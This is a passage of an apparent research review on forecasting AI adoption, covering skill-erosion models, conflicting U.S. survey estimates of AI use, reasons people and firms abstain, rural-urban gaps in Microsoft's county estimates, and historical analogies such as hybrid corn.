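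Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studied a similar model without the penalty and worked out the two turning points separately. A population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work. A population of AI users goes back only if people who stop using AI do well enough for others to copy them. They start with almost no skill, and many return to AI before they have relearned much. When copying depends only weakly on results, the benefit of AI has to fall below this value for the population to go back:

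$$\theta^* = \frac{\rho}{1 + \rho}$$

ρ compares how fast skills change with how often people change their habits. With ρ at 0.4, the population returns only if the benefit of AI is below 0.29, less than a third of the value of an expert's work. This threshold depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forget. But faster forgetting reduces the number of AI users needed to tip a population into dependence.

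Temporary price cuts could then have permanent effects. In simulations, Lambiotte raised the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time, as a period of low prices might, then returned it to 0.6. Use fell back in every simulation when the boost lasted 15 time units, but stayed high in every one when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the boost would have to last about four months for use to stay high.

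If this is right, some of the earlier tools need changing. The leaving rate in a lapse model would fall the longer people had used AI. Price cuts would still help identify slow adopters, but a later price rise would not show how many people would have stayed out at the higher price.

Simulations by Frigerio and colleagues also suggest why some holdouts might last. When people seldom change their habits, those who work without AI stay highly skilled and have less reason to switch. The population is then less likely to become locked into AI, but it splits into skilled independent workers and dependent users.

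Nobody has tested these models against data on AI adoption. Lambiotte did not calibrate his, and he treats everyone as identical and equally likely to meet. Frigerio and colleagues cite experiments showing that AI help can reduce people's unaided performance soon afterwards, but they acknowledge that this does not establish a lasting loss. The assumption that AI benefits experts and novices equally also matters. When Lambiotte let AI users benefit from their own skill, the range of AI benefits over which two outcomes are possible shrank from 0.24 to as little as 0.05. If AI becomes clearly better than expert work, both models give near-universal use whatever the history.

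*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a model in which people's ability collapses abruptly once a critical threshold of about 0.85 is passed. The model closely fits 102 scores from the international PISA school tests in 15 countries. But those scores measure what students know, not how much of their work they hand to AI, so the good fit is little evidence for a threshold in AI use.

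A better test would follow workers whose employer withdrew an AI tool or raised its price, and measure their unaided skill before and after. Lambiotte's model implies that a temporary advantage causes a lasting increase in use only if the advantage continues for long enough. It also implies that a group's ability to go back to working without AI depends more on the skill of its non-users and recent adopters than on its average skill.

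Roman and Bertolotti examine another way that use can fall. When they add supply and investment to their network of technologies, demand settles down if investment and the influence between technologies are both weak. If either is strong, demand goes through irregular booms and busts before collapsing to zero. They compare this with trading in NFTs (digital collectibles), which boomed and crashed from 2021 onward, and with the loss of interest in AI in the 1980s.

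The resemblance is only qualitative, and the parameters were chosen to illustrate possible behaviours, so the model doesn't give a probability or a date for a bust in AI. It also tracks total demand rather than individual users. A forecaster could use it as a reason to include a scenario in which AI use falls because investment dries up, but not to estimate how many people would stop using AI or whether they would return.

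## How many people and firms use AI, and why others do not

All the models in the previous section need a starting figure for how many people or firms use AI. Estimates from American surveys since late 2025 range from 18% to 78%. The surveyors counted different things, asked different people and weighted the answers differently, so a forecaster has to choose a measure before fitting a curve.

### The main measures

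The largest survey of firms is the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million employers outside farming and contacts a sixth of them every two weeks. It asks whether each business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, it also asked a longer set of questions about AI, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

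In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses from that period and found that 18% of firms used AI. These firms accounted for 32% of employment. The sampling error is tiny with that many responses, but only about one business in ten responded, so the result could still be wrong if firms that use AI were more or less likely to answer. Use had reached 24.6% by the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

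*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of firms used at least one AI technology, but most of the sample was British and German, and the figure for American firms was 78%. Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that the American figure is weighted by employment. The unweighted share among the 1,032 American firms that answered was 69.4%, which is close to the four-country average only by coincidence.

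More than half of the businesses in payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company, paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The records cover only Ramp's customers, not American firms in general.

Surveys of workers give figures in between. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask between 5,000 and 6,000 people each quarter, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In November 2025, 41% of the workforce did. Gallup's figure for August 2026 was 53%. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab monitor that compiles these surveys, reports that a third survey, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, recently found a fall in use at work, while the other two found continued increases.

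The Stanford monitor puts the share of people using AI at work or in their personal lives at 62% in May 2026. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 49% said they ever use AI chatbots. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026), a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, puts AI use at 57%, based on a 2025 wave of the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey. Microsoft estimates that only 31% of Americans aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, based on records of activity on its own software, adjusted for people who use other companies' devices. It also publishes estimates by county.

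| Source | Date | Who is counted | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues (Census) | Winter 2025–26 | Employers outside farming | Any business function, last two weeks | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
| Kent Applied (Census) | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | The same | The same | 24.6% of firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | Firms in four countries | Any of seven AI technologies | 69%; US 78%, weighted by employment |
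| FRED Blog (Ramp) | Sept. 2026 | Ramp's business customers | Paid for an AI product | More than half |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Nov. 2025 | Workforce | Generative AI for the job | 41% |
| Gallup | Aug. 2026 | Employees | AI at work, a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | May 2026 | Individuals | Generative AI, work or personal | 62% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Feb. 2026 | All adults | Ever use a chatbot | 49% |
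| Ford and Ford (Census) | 2025 | Adults, answering for their household | Any of seven uses, last two months | 57% |
| Microsoft | 2026 | People aged 15–64 | Estimated from software records | 31% |

### Why they differ

Weighting by employment matters because large firms are rare but employ most people. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten workers each and one with 1,000. If only the large firm uses AI, 1% of firms use it, but that firm employs about 50% of workers. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms and account for 56% of employment.

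Allen thinks differences in which firms the surveyors sample and how they weight them are the biggest reason the Census figure is so much lower than the executives' figure. The later Census results suggest these differences explain less than half of the gap. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%, which is still 46 points below the American executives' figure.

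The wording probably explains part of the remainder. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of seven items, including robotics, data processing with machine learning, image processing and "other". A factory manager who would not call a sorting machine AI may still tick one of them. The American figure falls from 78% to 54% when only text generation with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is counted.

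Survey results also depend on who answers. About 70% of the American respondents in the executive survey were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, whom the Atlanta Fed recruited by telephone. Census respondents are often more junior, and 10–11% of them answered "do not know" at the end of 2025. Executives may know more, but Allen notes they may also feel pressure to report using AI.

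The workers' answers suggest that the Census respondents miss some AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the winter supplement, firms that said their employees used AI for work tasks accounted for 41% of employment. Bick and colleagues found that 41% of workers use generative AI. Both figures can be right only if nearly every worker in those firms uses it and almost nobody elsewhere does. More likely, many employees use AI without the person who fills in the Census form knowing about it or counting it, although the worker survey may also overstate use.

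The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on the time period, even within one survey. In November 2025, 41% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their job, 35% that they had used it in the previous week, and 12% that they had used it every day.

Estimates of individual use differ partly because they cover different age groups. Pew's 49% includes people aged 65 and over, only 23% of whom use chatbots. Without them, the figure would be about 57%. Bick and colleagues and Microsoft both exclude that age group, but Microsoft's estimate is still the lowest. The Household Pulse Survey counts respondents as users if anyone in their household has used AI, which raises its figure.

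### The Census question changed

The U.S. Census Bureau first asked firms about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% said they used it (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). It asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase chosen to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", which includes drafting emails.

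The last survey with the old wording, in late October 2025, found that 10% of firms used AI, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). The first survey with the new wording found 17.3%. AI use cannot have grown that much in two weeks, so the new wording caused nearly all of the jump.

A forecaster who overlooked the change of wording would see adoption rise from 10% to 24.6% in about a year, but half of that gain comes from the new wording. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, growth from 10% to 24.6% leads to a forecast of about 49% a year later. With the effect of the wording removed, adoption grows from 17.3% to 24.6%, and the forecast is about 34%.

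Multiplying the old series by a constant does not make it comparable with the new one, because the new wording raised measured use by different amounts in different industries. Allen calculates increases of 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers were using AI in the office but not on the production line. It is safest to fit only the new series, though it covers less than a year, and to use the old one only as evidence that use was already growing.

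The old series also shows that a short slowdown can mean little. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Willison (2026) updated the chart in November 2026 in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Under the new wording, use among firms with at least 250 employees has risen steadily since the series restarted and now averages 40.7%. Willison also reports that a September 2026 executive order on "super intelligence" now affects the Bureau, so the wording may change again.

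Gallup's data have a smaller break. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup added a "don't know" option to its question about whether the respondent's employer has introduced AI, so answers from before and after the change are not comparable. The 53% comes from a separate question about the respondent's own use.

### Firms with no plans

In the winter supplement, 56.2% of American firms said that they did not expect to use AI in the next six months and 22.2% did not know, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Firms with no plans for the next six months may still adopt AI later. The Bureau also asked these firms why they did not expect to use it.

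Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, reports the reasons firms gave in a state whose figures closely match the national ones. About 63% of the firms with no plans to use AI said it was not applicable to their business. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, about 22% cited concerns about privacy or security, 7% cited cost and 6% cited a shortage of skilled workers. Since 56.4% of North Carolina firms had no plans to use AI, those answering "not applicable" make up about 36% of all firms in the state.

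The state's figures do not break down these reasons by firm size, but most of the answers must come from small firms, because 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. In the spring of 2026, fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees used it, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and 37% of those with at least 250. Between December and May, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

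Industry matters at least as much as size. In the same period, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers. At the end of 2025, 8% of firms in accommodation and food, which includes most restaurants, used it.

Some firms whose owners say AI is not applicable probably already have employees who use it. In accommodation and food, 8% of firms reported using AI, but 21% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs. In wholesale trade, the shares were 13% and 48%. Some of this difference arises because workers are concentrated in large firms.

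### Employees who have access and don't use it

Gallup's surveys show why some workers rarely or never use the AI their employer provides. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on 23,717 employees whom Gallup surveyed in February 2026. The table covers those whose organisations offer AI and compares the reasons given by people who never use it at work with those given by people who use it infrequently. Respondents could give more than one reason.

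| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Privacy is among the most common reasons people give for not using AI, but infrequent users cite it almost as often as non-users, so it does little to explain why some people never start. Concerns about ethics and usefulness differ much more between the two groups. In *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026), non-users also said they feared AI would replace them and felt unprepared to use it.

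Some people doubt that AI is useful because they have tried it. Fortune (2026) quotes a lawyer who used AI for legal research and found that it made up information, even with tools designed for legal work. She would count as a sceptic under Gallup's question, although a better tool might persuade her to use AI again.

Employees use AI much more often when it fits the way they already work and when their manager supports it. Among those who strongly agree that AI integrates well with their systems, 88% use it at least a few times a week, compared with 55% of the others. Among those who strongly agree that their manager supports its use, 78% use it that often, compared with 44% of the others. Kemp may be right in suggesting that employers could raise use by improving both, but frequent users are also more likely to learn how to fit AI into their work, and managers may give more support to teams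 that already use it. To find out whether these improvements raise use, an employer would have to make them in some teams and not others.

### Adults who don't use chatbots

In Pew's survey, 34% of adults aged 18 to 29 never use chatbots, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 58% of those aged 50 to 64 and 77% of those 65 and over. Pew asked the non-users about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, followed by concern about personal information (54%), distrust of the answers (45%), not knowing how to use chatbots (29%) and fear of what others would think (3%).

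Pew also asked how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next twelve months. Two-thirds (67%) said not too likely or not at all likely, 16% said somewhat likely, and 5% said extremely or very likely. The 40% who said "not at all likely" make up about 20% of all adults.

Ford and Ford have a more direct measure of refusal. The Household Pulse questionnaire asked respondents in households without AI use whether they had actively opted out of AI. Among those who said yes or no, 32.4% had, which would be 14% of all adults. But Ford and Ford excluded 583 of 2,645 people because they were not sure or had other missing answers. If none of those people had opted out, the share of adults who refuse AI would fall to about 11%. Neither figure includes people who refuse AI but live with someone who uses it.

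Age, income and education strongly predict whether someone uses AI, but among non-users, income and education hardly predict who has actively opted out. Age predicts it only for people aged 70 and over, who are about 22 percentage points less likely to have opted out than non-users under 30. Among non-users, women are 7.5 points more likely than men to have opted out, and people who work from home are about 10 points more likely than those who don't. White non-users are more likely to have opted out than Asian, Black or Hispanic non-users.

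Older people's low use of AI therefore seems to come more from lack of occasion or skill than from opposition. Ford and Ford suggest that the result for people over 70 may reflect how little they know about AI, since people cannot opt out of something they have hardly heard of. Some of these passive non-users might become refusers once they learn more.

Ford and Ford conclude that the gap in AI use is due to education and skill rather than access. Their evidence on access is weak because the Household Pulse Survey is conducted online. People without internet access, who are the most likely to lack access to AI, could not easily take part.

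### Four kinds of non-use

The people in these surveys differ widely in how likely they are to adopt AI. Some see no need for it, some lack access or skill, some refuse it on principle or out of distrust, and some are under a rule that forbids it. One person can belong to several groups, as the overlapping answers show.

| Kind of non-use | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| No perceived need | Firms that call AI "not applicable" | A tool that does a job they already have, or AI in software they already use |
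| No access or skill | Adults who do not know how to use chatbots | Devices, licences, training, simpler products |
| Refusal | Employees ethically opposed to AI | Better privacy or accuracy for some; perhaps nothing for others |
| Prohibition | Students in districts that ban AI | A decision by the authority that made the rule |

People who see no need for AI are probably the largest group of non-users, and telling them about it may not be enough to get them to use it. Ford and Ford cite a survey of 100,000 Danish workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who told some workers what AI could do in their jobs. This changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they used ChatGPT. In the threshold model, these people are below the break-even point, and a gain they can see in their own work would move them above it.

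Spending can reduce a lack of access or skill. In the same Danish survey, non-users' main barriers were employers' restrictions and a need for training. AI use also differs by household income. In the Household Pulse data, 39% of adults in the poorest households use AI, compared with 76% in households earning at least $150,000. Free chatbots make cost less of an obstacle than it was for tractors or home computers, so part of that difference comes from education and type of work.

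People who refuse to use AI need to be divided further by their reasons, because better tools can win over those who distrust the answers but may not persuade those with a moral objection. Someone who worries about personal data might accept a tool that runs on their own computer. Some people object ethically to how companies build AI, and others to its effect on jobs. Gallup's 43% doesn't separate these objections, and the surveys have not yet followed refusers for long enough to show how many change their minds.

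Education Week reported that the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A ban can end almost all in-school use across a district, and lifting it can restore that use within weeks. An adoption rate among non-users that changes smoothly over time cannot represent these sudden changes. A forecaster could instead estimate the chance that each ban is still in force in a given year and apply that to the number of students it covers.

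The adult surveys in the table leave out most of the students affected by bans. Students can also still use AI at home, so a survey asking whether they ever use it could show little change. Workplace bans have similar limits. Allen cites early surveys that found many employees used AI without their employer's knowledge or approval.

### People who stayed offline

The internet is the closest comparison for non-users who say they will never start using AI. In 2000, about half of American adults were offline. Of those, 57% told the Pew Internet Project that they did not plan to go online, and 32% (about 16% of all adults) said they definitely would not.

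In Pew's later surveys, about 15% of adults were offline in 2013, 7% in 2021, and about 5% since 2023. Around one in ten people aged 65 and over are still offline. Thirteen years after the original survey, the offline share was close to the share who had ruled out going online in that survey. After about twenty-five years, it was roughly a third of that.

Some of the fall in internet non-use since 2000 reflects generations replacing each other, not individuals changing their minds. Many of those who were offline in 2000 were already old and have since died, while nearly all young adults went online. Generational replacement has less scope to reduce chatbot non-use, because a third of adults under 30 do not use chatbots.

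The reasons people gave for staying offline resemble the reasons they now give for avoiding AI. In Pew's 2013 survey, 34% of offline adults said the internet was not relevant to them, 32% that it was difficult to use, 19% that it cost too much and 7% that it was not available to them. In 2021, after two decades of falling prices, a federal survey found that 58% of households without internet at home gave lack of need or interest as the main reason, and 18% gave cost.

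In 2026, 20% of adults said they were "not at all likely" to use a chatbot, slightly more than the 16% who ruled out the internet in 2000. The comparison is rough because Pew's 2026 question covered only the next twelve months, while its 2000 question had no time limit. If AI followed the same path as the internet, most of that 20% would still be non-users in the 2030s, and only a few percent of all adults would be non-users by about 2050.

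AI adoption may not follow the same path as internet adoption. People came under strong pressure to go online as employers, banks and government offices moved their services there, and the internet has no close substitute. The final share of non-users could be higher for chatbots than for the internet if people can get the same services without them, or lower if using AI requires only the telephone or computer they already have.

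### AI built into other products

The last possibility leads to an objection to counting holdouts at all. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and office programs suggest sentences as people type. The objection is that if AI is in everything, refusing it is meaningless, because a person who avoids chatbots still uses it.

Some people counted as non-users of AI do read AI summaries in search results. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers these summaries as well as chatbots, and 60% of adults read them, according to Digital Applied's *Pew 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's account of the findings. Even if every chatbot user reads the summaries, 11% of adults read them without ever using a chatbot. That is more than a fifth of the people whom Pew counts as non-users, and the true share is probably larger. In the Household Pulse data, 19.5% of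 adults reported using AI integrated into another product.

Both figures are probably too low because they include only the AI that people notice. According to the Stanford monitor, people may not report AI in tools such as spell checkers and autocomplete. If the definition includes spam filters, route planning and bank fraud detection, almost every adult with a phone or a bank account uses AI, and most did before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

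Whether people can refuse AI therefore depends on what counts as using it. If use means deliberately opening an AI tool and asking it to do something, anyone can refuse, and about half of adults do not use AI this way. If it means reading AI output that a product displays, people can avoid it only by skipping past it, changing their settings or switching to another product. If it means relying on any service that contains AI, refusing would require giving up much of modern life, and a forecast of 100% adoption would be nearly correct but uninformative.

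The objection is also right about what could happen to the measured figures. The 56% share of firms with no plans to use AI could fall quickly if their accounting or booking software added AI features, without any of them making a decision about AI. The share could equally stay high with the same software in use, because owners who do not think of the software as AI would still answer no.

Treating deliberate use and passive exposure as interchangeable definitions of AI adoption goes too far. A person who reads an AI summary in a search engine does not necessarily use AI to write letters, and a clinic cannot assume that this person will describe their symptoms to a chatbot. Deliberate use is the relevant measure for those decisions. Passive exposure is the better measure for a newspaper losing readers to AI summaries, because a reader who never clicks through is lost whether or not they wanted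 the summary.

Deliberate use and exposure also need different models. An S-curve can describe deliberate use, but the number of people exposed depends mainly on a few product decisions, which are hard to forecast from past adoption data. A search company can show AI summaries to all its users, or remove them, in a single day by changing a default setting. Even students whose school district bans chatbots can see AI-written answers at the top of a web search.

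## Rural gaps: slower adoption or a lower final level

Working-age Americans in metropolitan counties are about twice as likely to deliberately use AI as those in rural counties, according to Microsoft. The gap will close if rural areas are only a few years behind. But if adoption there stops at a lower level, some of the gap will be permanent, and a forecast that assumes the same final level for the whole country will be wrong about rural areas.

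Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, a Microsoft technical report, that 32.9% of people aged 15 to 64 use AI in metropolitan counties, compared with 21.8% in small-town counties and 16.2% in rural ones. Small-town counties are outside metropolitan areas and have 5,000 to 49,999 people living in towns, while rural counties have fewer than 5,000 town residents. Only a few percent of Americans live in rural counties under this definition, and about half of the people the Census Bureau classes as rural live in metropolitan counties.

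The rural gap also exists within a single state. In Minnesota, 28.4% of working-age people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 13.1% in rural ones, according to Axios (2026). Both figures are below the national average for their type of county, but the ratio between them is about the same as the national ratio.

### How Microsoft makes the county estimates

Microsoft can't count AI users directly, so Misra and colleagues build each county's figure in five steps:

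1. They take people who use a Microsoft computer for at least 90 minutes a month and measure how many of them use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot or another major AI service. They work out each person's county from the internet address.
2. They run these shares through a statistical model that smooths out the noise in counties with few users.
3. They replace the results for 268 of the 3,143 counties, where the data look unreliable, with a simpler estimate based on age and state.
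4. They adjust for how many residents have computers, smartphones and broadband, because the records come mainly from desktops and laptops.
5. They scale every county so that the national average matches Microsoft's separate national estimate, about 31%.

The model in step 2 is:

$$\ln\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i} = \alpha + x_i^{\top}\beta + s_{state(i)} + u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

μ is the share of people in county i who use AI, so the left side is the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users. α is a national baseline, x holds the county's age structure and its type (metropolitan, small-town or rural), and β measures how strongly each of these predicts use. s is an effect shared by the whole state, u makes the estimates for neighbouring counties more similar, and ε is the remaining variation. The more Microsoft users a county has, the more closely its estimate follows its own data.

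The estimate for a county with very few users comes almost entirely from the model's other terms. For Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 residents, these are its neighbours, its age structure and its rural status. The model uses counties with more data to estimate how much lower rural use is, then applies that difference to counties like Harding. This is a sensible way to fill in a map, but the smallest counties add almost no evidence of their own for a rural gap.

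Misra and colleagues' validation leaves out nearly all thinly populated counties, because it covers only the 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 regular Microsoft users. They refitted the model 51 times, each time leaving out one state (or Washington, D.C.) and predicting its counties from the national patterns. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full model's estimates and differed from them by 2.0 percentage points on average. But this compares two versions of the same model, which use the same company's records and the same adjustments for devices and broadband. A separate test found that the neighbour term improved predictions in three of the five largest states and made little difference or slightly worsened them in Texas and New York.

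Misra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independent county data on AI use to check their estimates against, and that Microsoft's users may differ from the general population. The rural estimate could be too high if rural residents who own a computer are more likely to do office work than their neighbours, or too low if people without a computer use AI on their phones more than the adjustment allows. The technical report does not give the size of the gap before the adjustments for devices and broadband, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from those adjustments.

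### How much of the gap comes from who lives there

A large national survey, such as Pew Research Center's from February 2026, could test the gap independently. Pew publishes chatbot use by sex, race, age, income and party, but not by type of community. The sample of 5,119 is big enough to compare metropolitan areas with the rest of the country, where about one American in seven lives. That would give roughly 700 respondents outside metropolitan areas and a margin of error of a little over 4 points. Microsoft's rural category is too small for this comparison. A group of 127 in the same survey has a margin of error of 10 points.

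Other evidence supports parts of the pattern. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) reports that more than half of urban respondents think AI is likely to act in the public interest, compared with less than 40% of rural ones. This is a difference in attitude, and people who never use AI may distrust it because they don't know it. Anthropic's Claude usage records, published in September 2025, ranked Washington, D.C., first in use per head and Utah second. Microsoft also ranks Utah near the top of the states and the Washington area first among the 35 largest metropolitan areas. The companies' agreement on some of the leading places is not evidence about small rural counties.

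*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes the evidence for geographic divides as strong and cites Madeleine Daepp and Scott Counts (2025) for the United States. Daepp and Counts, who work at Microsoft, counted searches for ChatGPT in the six months after its release in late 2022. People in coastal cities searched more than expected, and people in parts of the South, Appalachia and the Midwest searched less. When Daepp and Counts accounted for other differences between counties, the link with urban living weakened, and education became the strongest predictor of a county's interest in ChatGPT.

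A rough estimate suggests that age alone explains very little of the gap in chatbot use between cities and rural areas, at least below 65. Rural areas are older, so the estimate assumes that adults under 30, those aged 30 to 49 and those aged 50 to 64 make up 22%, 39% and 39% of working-age adults there, compared with 27%, 43% and 30% in cities. If each age group used chatbots at the rate in Pew's 2026 survey wherever they lived, 57% of working-age adults would use them in cities and 55% in rural areas.

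Education matters more. In a 2025 Pew survey, 18% of adults with no more than a high school education had used ChatGPT, compared with 33% of those with some college and about 51% of those with a degree. In metropolitan areas, around 36% of adults have a degree and about 35% have no more than a high school education, compared with 21% and 48% elsewhere. If education were the only difference, 34% of metropolitan adults and 30% of others would have used ChatGPT, which would make use 14% lower outside metropolitan areas. Microsoft's figures are 34% lower for small-town counties and 51% lower for rural counties than for metropolitan ones.

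On these numbers, education accounts for less than half of the small-town gap and a smaller part of the rural one. Occupation overlaps with education, so its effect can't be added to education's. Misra and colleagues found that counties with more manufacturing, farming, construction and mining had lower AI use after they controlled for county type, age and income. They do not report how much of the urban–rural gap these industries explain. The rest of the gap could come from broadband, distrust, knowing fewer people who use AI, or errors in Microsoft's estimates.

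Some small college towns have very high AI use. Fortune (2026) lists Williamsburg, Virginia, at 73.7% and Madison County, Idaho, at 67.7%, while the highest rate in any large metropolitan area is almost 40%. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that counties with a high share of residents aged 18 to 24 average 28.6%, compared with 20.3% elsewhere. These places show that living far from a big city is not itself a barrier, but they have too many students to be a guide to future use in farming counties.

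### Late, lower or slower

Suppose AI use in metropolitan counties follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80% and a growth rate of 0.6 a year, starting from 32.9%. If rural counties have the same ceiling and speed and are simply late, the length of the delay depends on the ratio of current users to users still to come in each area:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{32.9/(80-32.9)}{16.2/(80-16.2)} = \frac{1}{0.6}\ln\frac{0.699}{0.254} = 1.7 \text{ years}$$

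If cities have twice the use of rural areas, rural areas are therefore less than two years behind. The gap would widen slightly to almost 20 percentage points after about a year and a half, then close as cities approach their ceiling.

If the rural ceiling is 40%, both areas are at about the same stage of their own adoption curves today, and the gap between them will keep widening until it is close to 40 points.

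| Years from now | Metropolitan | Rural, late only | Rural, ceiling of 40% | Rural, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 45% | 25% | 22% | 21% |
| 2 | 56% | 37% | 28% | 26% |
| 3 | 65% | 48% | 32% | 32% |
| 5 | 75% | 67% | 37% | 45% |
| 10 | 80% | 79% | 40% | 69% |

After three years, rural use would be 48% if rural areas are adopting later and 32% if their use levels off at 40%. A survey of 1,000 rural residents has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily distinguish the two. After one year, the forecasts would be only 3 points apart, which is too close for the survey to tell them apart.

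The last column of the table gives rural areas the same 80% ceiling as the cities but a growth rate of 0.325 a year instead of 0.6. This curve stays within 2 points of the curve with the 40% ceiling for three years, but is almost 30 points higher after ten. Three years of data are therefore enough to rule out a simple delay in rural areas, but not to tell whether adoption there will stop at 40% or take an extra decade to reach 80%. Early national data can't determine a national ceiling for the same reason.

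The size of the gap provides a second test. If two areas share a ceiling L and a speed, the gap between them can never exceed

$$G_{max} = L\,\frac{\sqrt{R}-1}{\sqrt{R}+1}$$

where R is one area's ratio of current to future users divided by the other's, here 0.699/0.254 or 2.75. This gives 19.8 points. The speed is not in the formula, so the limit holds however fast AI spreads. It does depend on the ceiling, but even with a ceiling of 100% the gap could reach only about 23 points. If Microsoft's gap between metropolitan and rural counties, now 16.7 points, grew well beyond 23 with no change in method, a delay alone could not explain it.

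Growth rates give an earlier hint than the gap. In the first year of the example, use grows by 36% in the cities, while in rural areas it grows by 56% if they are late, 37% if they have the lower ceiling and 28% if they are slower. Rural areas that are catching up grow proportionally faster than the cities, even while the gap in percentage points is still widening. A forecaster who sees the gap widen next year should therefore check proportional growth before concluding that rural areas are falling behind for good.

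The assumed speed of 0.6 a year is probably too high for this measure. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports national use of 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of Microsoft's September update, gives 33.0% for the second. With an 80% ceiling, that is a growth rate of about 0.35 a year. One quarter is little evidence, and use may dip when students leave for the summer. But at that speed the rural delay is almost three years. Three years from now, rural use would be 34% if rural areas are late and 26% if their ceiling is 40%. That difference is still measurable, but only half as large as in the example.

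### Hybrid corn: lower ceilings that rose

Zvi Griliches faced the same choice with hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that farmers have to buy again every year. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a logistic curve to the share of each state's corn land planted with hybrid seed, and gave each state its own starting date, speed and ceiling. Iowa went from 10% to 90% in about four years in the late 1930s. Alabama's adoption was slower, and it started roughly a decade later because seed companies developed hybrids for the large Midwestern markets first.

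Griliches attributed all three differences to profit. Seed companies entered the most profitable regions first, and farmers adopted faster and in greater numbers where the extra yield was worth more. He estimated each state's ceiling by eye, plotting its data on graph paper that turns a logistic curve into a straight line and trying different ceilings until the points lined up. His estimate was 100% for Iowa, about 80% for Alabama, and lower still for some other states.

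In *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980), Robert Dixon re-examined the question with data for later years. Nearly all the states had gone on to plant close to 100% of their corn land with hybrids, including those where adoption had been late and slow and Griliches had estimated much lower ceilings. Dixon also found that curves with a longer tail fitted many states better than the logistic curve. The link between profit and the speed of adoption held up better than the ceilings did.

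In his reply, Griliches argued that the ceiling should change with economic conditions, since the hybrids kept improving. On that view, 80% may have been a fair estimate of Alabama's ceiling with the seed available in the mid-1950s. It was a poor forecast because the seed improved, and AI tools are changing much faster than corn seed did.

Southern farmers planted much less corn after the 1940s, which probably also helped the hybrid share reach 100%. The land they took out of corn was probably where hybrids were least profitable, and removing it would have raised the hybrid share of the remaining land even if no reluctant farmer switched. Rural AI use could rise in the same way, as younger generations replace older ones, but it could stay low if young people move to the cities.

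### Electricity, telephones and broadband

Farm electricity is a much more extreme case of a gap that widened for years before it closed. The figures come from the government's *Historical Statistics of the United States*.

| Year | Farms with electricity | Other homes with electricity | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 3.9% | 69.4% | 65.5 |
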